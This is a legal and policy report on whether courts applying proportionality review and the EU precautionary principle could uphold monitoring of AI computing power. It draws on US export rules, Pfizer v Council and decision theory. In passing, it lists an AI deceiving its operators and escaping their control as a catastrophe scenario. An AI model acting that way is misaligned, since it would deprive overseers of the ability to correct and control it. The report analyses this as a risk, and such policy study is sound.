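# Proportionality and low-probability AI catastrophes: what evidence could justify intrusive oversight of computing power

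## What does proportionality review ask, and what would compute monitoring involve?

Proportionality review is the test that courts in much of the world apply when a public authority limits a right. It grew out of German administrative law, and both the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights use versions of it. The test is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to see computing power, or "compute", as a means by which they could monitor AI development. Training the largest AI models takes many specialized chips, which most developers rent from firms that know who their customers are. Requiring those firms to report to the state or admit inspectors would limit their customers' privacy and business confidentiality. Whether a court would uphold such a requirement depends largely on what the state can show about the danger.

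### The steps of the review

Suppose a town bans bicycles from its main shopping street after several collisions with pedestrians, and a cyclist challenges the ban. The court first asks whether the aim is legitimate, and pedestrian safety plainly is. The ban must then be suitable, which means only that it helps achieve the aim, and fewer bicycles should mean fewer collisions. It must also be necessary, which is harder to show. If a walking-pace speed limit or a Saturday-only ban would protect pedestrians equally well, the town should have chosen that instead. Even if nothing milder would work as well, the court must still balance what cyclists lose against what pedestrians gain. A ban that sends thousands of commuters on a long detour to prevent one minor injury a year would fail this last step.

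Some courts also use "necessity" in another sense, to ask whether there is a real problem to solve. In the town's case, they would ask whether the collisions happened and how often.

American courts mostly address these questions with a less structured test. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, and judges often decide what is reasonable by weighing the intrusion on privacy against the government's need for the search. They usually require a warrant and a specific ground for suspicion, but there are exceptions, and whether compute monitoring would fit one is a separate constitutional dispute.

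### Known risk, deep uncertainty and hypothetical danger

The AI catastrophes at issue are mostly of three kinds. The US Commerce Department named all three in a draft regulation of January 2024, reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. An AI system might make it much easier for people without training to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws across so many targets that a cyberattack becomes a disaster. Or it might deceive the people who run it and escape their control.

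The law treats a danger differently depending on how much is known about it. A known risk has a track record from which people can calculate its frequency, as insurers do for house fires and a town can do for collisions. Under deep uncertainty, experts have some evidence. They can describe how the harm would come about and may have tested some of the steps, but they cannot agree on a probability or defend the one they offer. A purely hypothetical danger is one that somebody can describe but nobody has evidence for.

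Economists usually credit Frank Knight (1921) with distinguishing measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. The boundary between deep uncertainty and bare hypothesis probably matters more to courts, because a precautionary law may let the state act under deep uncertainty but still forbid it to act on conjecture. Which of these categories each possible AI catastrophe belongs in depends on evidence from tests and incidents, which changes quickly.

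### A law with three levels

Suppose a legislature passes a law on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet, and the law covers every customer who rents more than a set amount. Three versions of this law, which differ in how intrusive they are, serve as the test case throughout this report.

**Level 1: identity and quantity.** The provider reports who the customer is and how much compute the customer uses, which is roughly what an electricity company knows about a household. Providers hold most of this already. As Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, they bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into a total number of computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 percent of the time, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations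 in ninety days. (The provider knows the chips and the days exactly; the 40 percent it may have to estimate.)

Egan and Heim conclude that cloud-access controls based on such figures need no privacy trade-off. That seems a little too strong. Giving a record to the state is different from keeping it for billing, and a series of these reports would show when a company began a large project, roughly what it spent, and whether it was expanding or in trouble, though not what it was making.

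At **Level 2**, the report also includes the workload's purpose, such as training a new model, running an existing one for the public, simulating proteins, or rendering a film. This exposes a customer's research direction and commercial plans, sometimes months before the customer would announce them. It is also less reliable than a count of chip-hours, because the customer states the purpose, and a customer with something to hide will lie unless the provider can check the statement against technical signs.

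**Level 3: content.** Inspectors may read code, training data or logs without grounds to suspect the particular customer, which in legal terms is a suspicionless search. The exposure now extends well beyond the firm that rents the chips. Training data may include the medical records or private messages of people who have never heard of the provider, and a running model's logs can contain whatever its users typed. The code may be the firm's most valuable secret, and any copy in a government office is another that could be stolen.

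### What the US government has proposed and what is in force

Two American measures are examples of the lower levels. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the earlier one, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), as a draft regulation on January 29, 2024. Its two main duties applied to US firms that rent out computing infrastructure. Under a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, these firms would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, they would also have had to report any transaction in which a foreign person could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

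The provider would have had 15 days to file a report. According to the text in AGORA, the report had to give the customer's name and ultimate owner, address, means of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account. It also had to give the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. Most of this information belongs to level 1. But the duty arose only for AI training of a certain kind, so the department would have learned something about the workload just by receiving a report, and officials could then have asked for more about any activity that raised national security concerns. The proposal therefore fits best between levels 1 and 2. It went beyond both in one respect, since providers also had to describe how trained model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) were kept safe and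 to list recent thefts. The reporting clause did not give inspectors general access to code, data or logs, and it did not cover customers who were US persons.

The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 order when he took office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, but he left the 2021 order on customer identity in place. AGORA still listed the regulation as proposed in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since.

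The other measure, an interim final rule from the Bureau, has been in force since November 19, 2026. A rule of this kind binds at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that already served such customers has 90 days to obtain a license.

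"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The Bureau adds up the chips in linked data centers, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. The unit measures capacity, whereas the 2024 proposal concerned the total operations in a training run. A facility exactly at the threshold, running at full capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure that the 2023 order used to identify the largest models. The threshold therefore covers much smaller facilities than one designed to catch only the biggest training runs would.

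This changed the Bureau's earlier position. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The Bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to stop this circumvention. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) The announcement does not use the risk of an AI catastrophe to justify the rule.

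The 2026 rule is a licensing control, not a reporting duty, but complying with it requires level 1 information. The exporter must find out who the data center's customers are, who owns them, and how much capacity they receive; what they compute does not affect the trigger. The Bureau had already set a similar requirement in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of January 15. One condition for favorable review of certain chip exports to China was that the recipient screen remote users through rigorous know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks run on account holders.

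Compute also triggers legal duties in the EU. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds up the compute used for a model's pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Those duties fall on the model's developer, not on the cloud provider.

### Where the review comes under strain

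Every step in the bicycle case relied on the same accident record. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, which could kill millions of people.

The legitimate aim requirement is the easiest to meet, and perhaps too easy. Preventing mass death is a proper aim at any probability, so level 3 passes this step as readily as level 1.

Suitability requires a link between the measure and the harm, and compute is only a proxy for danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends the proxy on the grounds that training compute tracks a model's performance, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article also concedes that compute does not track every risk, and it cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a developer could reach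 the same capability after three years with a sixteenth of the compute, and a fixed reporting threshold would miss it. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Evasion is another problem. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021 on checking customers' identity, some respondents told the Bureau of Industry and Security that capable attackers would get around the checks. Courts usually ask only that a measure make some contribution, so level 1 would probably survive these objections, although no government could point afterwards to a fall in the number of catastrophes.

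To judge necessity, a court compares measures that would work equally well. The 2021 respondents proposed letting providers fit their checks to the risk, or confining the rules to the services that attackers use most. A court would consider milder alternatives of this sort. An agency could test both ideas against past cases of ordinary cyberattacks, but neither the government nor its critics have such data for a catastrophe without past cases. The government can always argue that only level 3 would catch a customer who lies at level 2, and its critics can always argue that level 1, followed by a warrant when something looks wrong, would work as well.

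The other sense of necessity, that the threat is real, is no easier to establish, and the 2024 notice relies on two standards of evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified identity checks by citing past events, in which foreign hackers had rented US servers to steal data and spy, then moved quickly to new ones. It justified the reports on AI training by citing what such actors "could" do with large models and the "considerable concern" this had raised. A court might accept the hackers' record as proof of a known risk and still ask what evidence, beyond concern, supported the reports on AI training.

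Deep uncertainty causes the most difficulty at the balancing step. The benefit of monitoring is the number of deaths in the catastrophe multiplied by the amount by which monitoring lowers its probability. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, cutting its yearly probability by one in 100,000 saves a hundred lives a year on average, while cutting it by one in a billion saves one life a century. The first benefit would justify a good deal of intrusion and the second hardly any, but under deep uncertainty no expert can tell the court which estimate is closer to the truth. The costs are easier to see. Respondents in 2021 expected substantial compliance costs, and some warned that the power to cut off foreign users would drive customers to providers abroad. A court that resorted to multiplying deaths by probability would have a different problem, because a large enough death toll outweighs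 any such cost at almost any probability, and level 3 would then pass as easily as level 1.

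## How much scientific evidence does EU law require for a precautionary measure?

EU law has a rule for harms that experts can describe but cannot quantify. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before science has established that it is real or how large it is. The EU treaties name the principle without defining it, so the courts have had to work out how much evidence is enough, mostly in disputes about food, medicines and pesticides. The leading case is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), known in English as *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. (The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, hears companies' challenges to EU measures. Appeals go to the Court of Justice.)

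### An antibiotic in animal feed

For more than thirty years, farmers had mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed, which made chickens, pigs and calves gain weight faster on less food. Doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin, but French doctors used a close relative, pristinamycin. A newer relative, Synercid, was not yet on the European market. Both related drugs could serve as a last resort for hospital patients whose infections no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment.

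The fear was that constant low doses would favor resistant bacteria in the animals' guts, and that those bacteria, or just their resistance genes, would reach people through meat, manure or contaminated water. Bacteria that survive virginiamycin can also survive related antibiotics, so a patient's last-resort drug might fail. Both sides accepted that nobody had yet shown this happening with these drugs.

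Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. Its own veterinary laboratory conceded that there was no serious danger at the time, because Danish hospitals did not use the related drugs. The European Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which largely disagreed with Denmark. The committee found no new evidence that resistance passed to bacteria in the human gut, and no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general worry about resistance genes in livestock, but thought that nobody could complete a risk assessment without figures for how much resistance animals pass on. It was confident that no harm would occur while researchers gathered those figures, and that existing surveillance of bacteria would detect any significant rise in resistance.

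Denmark submitted one more study, in which a resistance gene had moved between bacterial strains in the guts of live rats. The committee replied in one sentence that the study added nothing new.

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives that December. It relied on the rat study, parts of the committee's analysis, and reports from the World Health Organization and several national bodies. The Dutch health council, for example, had judged a phase-out necessary while admitting that nobody knew how much farm use contributed to resistance in people.

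Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). Pfizer lost the case itself in September 2002.

### How much proof is enough

At the hearing, the judges asked Pfizer what evidence would have justified the ban. The company named the first infection, the first colonization of a human gut, or the first transfer to a person. The court replied that these were the very events the principle exists to prevent, so an authority need not wait for them. **Conclusive proof is therefore not required.**

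In this case, conclusive proof might never have come. Experts for both sides agreed that the bacteria are so common, in vegetables and fish as well as meat, that tracing one to its source is close to impossible. The Council's expert said that nobody can observe two bacteria exchanging a gene.

**But a "purely hypothetical" risk is not enough.** In a companion judgment of the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance said the risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts. The judges distinguished a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which involves some probability that the harm will occur. Nobody can prove that an additive is perfectly safe, so an authority that could demand zero risk could ban any additive.

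The scientific committee had wanted quantitative evidence before authorities acted. The court did not require it, and held that the committee, like Pfizer, had misunderstood the precautionary principle. EU law therefore lets an authority act under deep uncertainty, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

The virginiamycin ban met that standard because there was evidence for the separate links in the chain. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in treated animals. They had found the same resistance gene in animal bacteria and in bacteria that had infected French hospital patients, and had observed that gene moving between bacteria inside rats. No study covered the whole route from farm to patient. Pfizer's best counter-evidence was that the related drugs still worked well in France and the United States after many years of virginiamycin use on farms. The court did not refute this, but held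 that contrary evidence did not by itself show that the Council had exceeded its discretion.

**A scientific risk assessment must come before a precautionary measure.** Experts must identify the hazard, characterize it, assess people's exposure to it and characterize the resulting risk, following the principles of excellence, independence and transparency. The assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow, but an authority facing an urgent problem may act before a full assessment is possible. The authority, not the experts, then decides how much risk society should accept. It can consider how severe the harm would be, how long it would last and whether it would be reversible.

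**An authority that rejects its experts' conclusions must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.** It may rely on a further opinion from the same committee, on other evidence of at least equal weight, or on the parts of the opinion it accepts. The Council relied on parts of the opinion, agreeing with much of the committee's analysis but not with its advice to wait. The court accepted this because scientists have no democratic mandate and expertise alone cannot justify the use of public power.

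### Manifest error and the costs of the ban

When an authority has to make complex scientific judgments, EU judges look only for a "manifest error", a misuse of powers, or a clear excess of discretion, so the court did not ask whether the Council was right about virginiamycin. A manifest error is roughly one so plain that the authority's conclusion is implausible on the evidence before it.

The court was equally restrained in reviewing proportionality and would strike down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. Pfizer had two plausible arguments that it was. Specialists agreed that the main cause of resistance in people was doctors' overuse of antibiotics, which the ban did nothing about. The Council had also failed to stop imports of meat from animals raised on virginiamycin. The judges answered that a measure can be suitable even if it addresses only part of a problem.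 They agreed with Pfizer that the risk from imports was not negligible, but imports equalled only 2.3 percent of the EU's own meat production, and the Council could deal with European farms first and foreign ones later.

On necessity, Pfizer proposed waiting for research already under way, having vets control the doses, lowering the age at which animals stopped receiving the drug, or phasing it out gradually. But experts regarded resistance as virtually irreversible, so an authority that wrongly waited could not easily undo the damage. The court also required Pfizer to show that its milder measures would protect health, and held that it had not.

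At the balancing step, the ban's disadvantages were real but limited. Spanish pork and beef producers expected to lose about 30 million euros. Sweden, which had banned such additives in 1986, had serious animal health problems for about three years, after which better hygiene largely solved them. Its poultry farmers lost about 12 million kronor and its pig farmers 74 million. Industry groups warned that sicker animals would need more antibiotics as treatment, so the ban might increase resistance, an example of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's general objection that precautions carry their own risks. The court noted that experts disagreed about the effect on resistance, and that constant low doses might breed more resistance than short courses of treatment.

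The judges also gave weight to the Council's limits on the ban. The Council left four other antibiotics on the market, allowed most member states a six-month transition, and required the Commission to reconsider the decision by the end of 2000. The court treated cost-benefit analysis as one form of the proportionality test and found enough of it in the national reports that the institutions had received, although nobody had calculated an expected number of deaths. Public health took precedence over economic interests, and the Council decided what level of risk was unacceptable.

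### How other cases changed the test

The Commission had set out its understanding of the precautionary principle in a Communication of February 2000, more than a year after the ban. It wrote that precaution applies when the science is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain and there are indications that the effects could be dangerous. It also wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with similar measures already taken, based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to revision as the science develops. The court treated the document as broadly a statement of existing law. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the two judgments largely reaffirm the Commission's principles.

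Several other rulings made the test easier to satisfy, beginning with *Alpharma*, decided on the same day as *Pfizer*. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the scientific committee about it. The court repeated that an authority may skip this consultation only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of objectivity, but found that both conditions were met. The institutions already had opinions on related antibiotics, and could reasonably ban a whole class of products used both in feed and in human medicine.

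In *Gowan* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld tight restrictions on fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones. It confirmed that inconclusive studies can support a restriction as long as real harm to health remains likely if the risk materializes. The EU courts reached a similar result on neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees. The Commission had restricted three of them in 2013 after a review by the European Food Safety Authority. In *Bayer CropScience* (2018), the General Court held that the Commission had to show that the substances no longer met the conditions for approval, but could do so with solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021 and agreed that an authority need not wait for ongoing studies.

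Other rulings went against the authorities. In *Artegodan*, decided two months after *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's order to withdraw several appetite suppressants. The court held that the Commission lacked the power to issue the order, and added that experts had changed their standard for judging whether the drugs worked without any new data to justify the change. The Court of Justice later upheld the annulment on the first ground alone. The Court of First Instance also broadened the precautionary principle by describing it as a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment, and the inclusion of safety would matter to anyone who wanted to apply the principle to AI.

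On the same day as *Bayer CropScience*, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their costs and benefits. In August 2025, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the EU's classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The expert committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors because it used a density figure for single particles, although the particles clump together and then take up more room in the lungs. That case concerned a hazard classification rather than a precautionary ban, but it shows that judges can find a manifest error in a scientific assessment.

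In *Blaise* (2019), by contrast, French activists who had damaged containers of the weedkiller Roundup argued that EU pesticide law was too lax to satisfy the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice upheld the law, again checking only for manifest error. But it stressed that authorities must take account of the most reliable recent research and may not simply prefer the studies that a manufacturer submits.

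### Whether the courts really check the evidence

Critics say that judges recite a demanding standard and then defer, and they can cite much of the *Pfizer* judgment as evidence. The court insisted on expert advice but upheld a ban that the official experts had not supported. It held that the committee's one-sentence reply on the rat study was not a scientific opinion, and that the national officials who had also considered the study were not independent. But it excused the lack of a proper opinion because it found that the institutions already knew enough.

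Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, acknowledges this leniency but defends the court's overall approach. He argues that scientists can say how uncertain a risk is, but whether society should run it is a political question that judges are no better placed than scientists to answer. Courts can still make sure that the authority consulted suitable experts, explained any disagreement with them and used the best available data. He considers these requirements a real safeguard against abuse.

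The later cases partly support him. Judges have annulled measures when an authority left out a step or a relevant fact, as in the fipronil and titanium dioxide cases, but rarely just because the evidence seemed weak. A government that had completed every step could therefore expect to win most disputes about whether a risk existed, even if many specialists disagreed with it.

### Privacy instead of property

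EU courts would not necessarily treat compute monitoring the same way. Pfizer lost sales, investments and, by its own account, many jobs, and EU courts readily put public health ahead of such interests. Monitoring would limit privacy and data protection. The Court of Justice reviews limits on these rights more strictly and allows only what is strictly necessary.

That difference would probably matter most at the necessity step. Pfizer had to show that milder measures would work, whereas a government defending surveillance would have to show that they would not. The Council also had wide discretion partly because the treaties give it political responsibility for agriculture, a reason that would not apply to a surveillance law. A court might reasonably defer to the authority on whether advanced AI poses a risk but decide for itself whether the intrusion is necessary. The courts did not have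 to settle this in *Pfizer* or the later product cases.

The burden would also fall on different people. Pfizer made the suspect product and profited from it, whereas most customers who rent large amounts of compute are doing nothing dangerous. A film studio, for example, would have to report, as would the developer of a frontier model. At level 1 the information is mostly commercial, at least when the customer is a company, so the product cases remain a fairly close comparison. The comparison is much weaker at level 3, which also exposes outsiders' private data.

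Monitoring is less restrictive than a ban in one respect, because it doesn't stop anyone from using a product. The scientific committee preferred surveillance to a ban on virginiamycin. But that surveillance would have tracked bacteria, so it would not have intruded on anyone's privacy.

The objection that customers would evade the rules by moving abroad resembles Pfizer's complaint about imported meat. Imports were a few percent of production, so the court's answer would help a government only if a similarly small share of customers moved. Foreign cloud services might attract a much larger share of the customers the state most wanted to monitor.

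### What a risk assessment for AI would contain

A legislature that wanted to rely on *Pfizer* would need evidence for each part of the assessment. Take the fear that an AI system could help an untrained person make a biological weapon:

| Part of the assessment | Virginiamycin | AI help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Bacteria in treated animals become resistant | A model gives accurate help with steps that normally require training |
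| Characterize it | Resistant bacteria also survive related human drugs | Trials measure how much better novices do with the model than without it |
| Assess exposure | Bacteria can reach people through meat, manure or water | Researchers estimate who can get the model, bypass its safeguards and obtain materials |
| Characterize the risk | Last-resort drugs could fail in hospital patients | Experts describe the likelihood and scale of an attack, and how unsure they are |

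Regulators would not have to wait for an attack, or for an experiment that reproduced one from start to finish. Tests of the separate steps could be enough, as they were for the antibiotic virginiamycin in *Pfizer*, but a scenario without such tests probably would not be. On its own, the "considerable concern" behind the US Commerce Department's proposal to require reports on AI training would look to an EU court much like the conjecture that *Pfizer* rules out.

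The comparison with the antibiotic case makes the evidence for an AI catastrophe look stronger than it is in one respect. Doctors already knew that bacteria become resistant and that patients die when drugs fail. They were unsure only whether farm use of one antibiotic added to a problem that hospitals already faced. In the AI case, the final harm is also unprecedented, so a risk assessment would have to rely on indirect evidence for more of the causal chain. This is hardest for scenarios in which a system escapes its operators' control, because researchers have less experience with how such events would unfold than with infections or weapons.

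A government might rely on *Alpharma* to argue that all models above a certain training threshold form a class, and that it need not assess each one. The antibiotics in that case were linked by their use in both feed and medicine, and the institutions had research on how resistance spread among related drugs. Large AI models are less closely linked, since two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in the information about pathogens they contain and in how well their safeguards work. A class-wide argument is more convincing for level 1, which only identifies who is working at that scale, than for inspecting any particular customer's data.

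The experts would also have to be independent. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, including the results of tests on unreleased models. An authority could use this evidence, but after *Blaise* it should not give those results more weight than reliable outside research just because the developer supplied them. The EU's AI Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the Commission to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The panel's opinion would serve the same purpose as the animal nutrition committee's. If the panel found the evidence inadequate, the legislature could still act, but it would have to answer the panel's reasoning with scientific evidence of similar quality.

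An EU court judges a measure on the evidence that was or should have been available when the authority adopted it, as the Court of First Instance confirmed in *Alpharma*. Antibiotic resistance in farm animals changes over years, but a new AI model can make test results obsolete within months. A court could therefore uphold a monitoring law based on an assessment that no longer described any model in use, unless the legislature had set a date for reconsidering the law, as the Council did for the virginiamycin ban.

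## Should a decision-maker weigh expected harm or guard against the worst case?

Under the precautionary principle, an authority may act before the science is settled if it has more than conjecture to go on. Decision theorists disagree about the separate question of how much intrusion the danger justifies. Some would weigh every outcome by its probability, while others would consider only the worst outcome and try to avoid it. German constitutional theory has its own method, which scores the intrusion, the danger and the evidence on a short scale.

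### Expected value

Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill ten million people and that monitoring would cut its yearly probability, p, by a tenth. Monitoring would then save an average of p × 1,000,000 lives a year.

| Yearly probability p | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| 10^-8 (one in 100 million) | 0.01 |
| 10^-4 (one in 10,000) | 100 |
| 10^-2 (one in 100) | 10,000 |

Everything depends on p, which is the number nobody knows.

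A decision-maker can sometimes manage without a precise estimate of the probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) recommends break-even analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall. Suppose monitoring costs $500 million a year and the state will spend $10 million to save a life. Monitoring then has to save 50 lives a year, which it does if the probability p is at least one in 20,000. An analyst who could show that p was between 10^-4 and 10^-2 could recommend monitoring, but a range of 10^-8 to 10^-2 would be too wide to justify it. Evidence for a lower bound on the probability is therefore more useful than a precise estimate.

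The other two inputs are also doubtful. The $500 million leaves out the loss of privacy, which has no market price, and the one-tenth reduction is a guess. If monitoring cut the probability by only a hundredth, p would have to be at least one in 2,000.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. The three benefits in the table average about 3,367 lives a year, but 99 percent of that comes from the highest estimate, so the most pessimistic expert would effectively decide the matter. Sunstein also objects that treating unknown probabilities as equally likely is arbitrary, since by assumption nobody has a reason to think they are.

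American regulators have faced this difficulty since 1981, when cost-benefit analysis became central to federal rulemaking. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science still has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes. One response has been to ignore risks that nobody can quantify. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not calculate the risk. In practice, this treats the probability of an attack as zero, which is harder to defend than most other guesses.

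### Posner's cost-benefit approach

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that rough figures are better than none. His method compares the yearly cost of protection with the expected yearly loss. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) applies this method to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Better warnings and emergency services would have saved many of the victims, probably for less than the average yearly loss from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would have saved more, but in most places it would have cost more than it was worth.

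Posner treated the loss of civil liberties as one more harm to weigh. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, he wrote that the legal profession might be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous measures against terrorism reduce liberty.

Weighing expected harm works well when the probability is reasonably firm. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, puts the expected deaths from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, based on tracking nearby objects and studying past impacts. The method works much less well for another of Posner's examples, the fear that a particle accelerator could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One team of physicists put the upper limit on this risk at one in 500 million a year. Another put it at one in 500,000, but its estimates ranged from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion under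 other assumptions.

Posner valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, a figure that Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, ridiculed. At that value, the second team's two extremes imply that the expected loss from the same machine is at most $12 billion a year or at most $1,200 a year. Later theoretical work strengthened the case that the accident is impossible, so physicists could rely on a well-tested theory, while AI researchers have nothing as solid.

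Parson agrees with Posner that society neglects these dangers, but finds that Posner reached his conclusions through separate arguments about each danger and applied the general method unevenly. Posner, writing more than two decades ago, also set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of further scientific progress.

Even with firm probabilities, a decision-maker could go wrong by judging each threat separately. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once. Their examples of prevention include inspection and surveillance to stop nuclear terrorism. If ten such programs each cost a tenth of national income, a country might sensibly pay for any one of them but could not pay for all ten. Intrusions on privacy can add up in a similar way, which a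 court would miss if it reviewed compute monitoring alone.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Expected-value calculations are easy to parody because a large enough harm can justify almost any precaution. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a satirical blogger who puts the expected cost of an attack by moon men at 1,500 and the cost of blowing up the moon first at 1,000, and concludes that blowing up the moon is the only rational course. Healy adds that Posner uses much the same method on self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent robots. The comparison is a little unfair, since Posner dismissed both risks as remote, but the parody shows how easily the arithmetic can hide an invented probability.

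The economist Martin Weitzman found a more serious version of the problem in climate economics. It concerns the "tail" of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes. For example, suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and each tenfold rise in the death toll makes a disaster twenty times less likely. The expected deaths are then 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If each tenfold rise makes a disaster only five times less likely, the expected deaths are 100, 200, 400 and so on. The total then keeps growing as the analyst adds larger disasters, so the answer depends on where the analyst stops.

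Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that deep uncertainty tends to produce this result. Limited observations leave us unsure how variable the climate is, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extremes more probable. He then asked how much present consumption people should give up for a little more in the future. A little more is worth a great deal to someone close to destitution, and in his model, as consumption approaches that point, its value rises faster than the probability falls. The amount worth giving up therefore has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

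An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman did this by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 percent and the answer can be far larger. The result therefore depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

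Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that extreme outcomes can matter greatly but argues that Weitzman's dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. Society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be ruinously expensive. The theorem also requires the probability of extreme losses to fall slowly enough as the losses get larger. Nordhaus studied ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that very deep falls were too rare to meet this condition at normal levels of risk aversion.

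Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and that standard climate models also depend on assumptions about extreme warming that nobody can check. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, reports that two of three widely used climate models do not support the theorem, while the third supports it at low discount rates.

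Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention, but his figures on past wars and depressions can't show how bad an unprecedented AI disaster might be. His observation that the theorem contains no policies is more useful for compute monitoring. However terrible an outcome is, it is no reason to prefer a measure that would not make it less likely, so a government that cites human extinction in support of monitoring has to explain how monitoring would reduce that risk. Reports from cloud providers might help the authorities find a small group that rented chips to prepare an attack, but they would do little about a state that built its own data centers.

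### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Under maximin, the decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose 2006 argument Sunstein discusses, illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly better.

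If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might well prefer the gamble for $100. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
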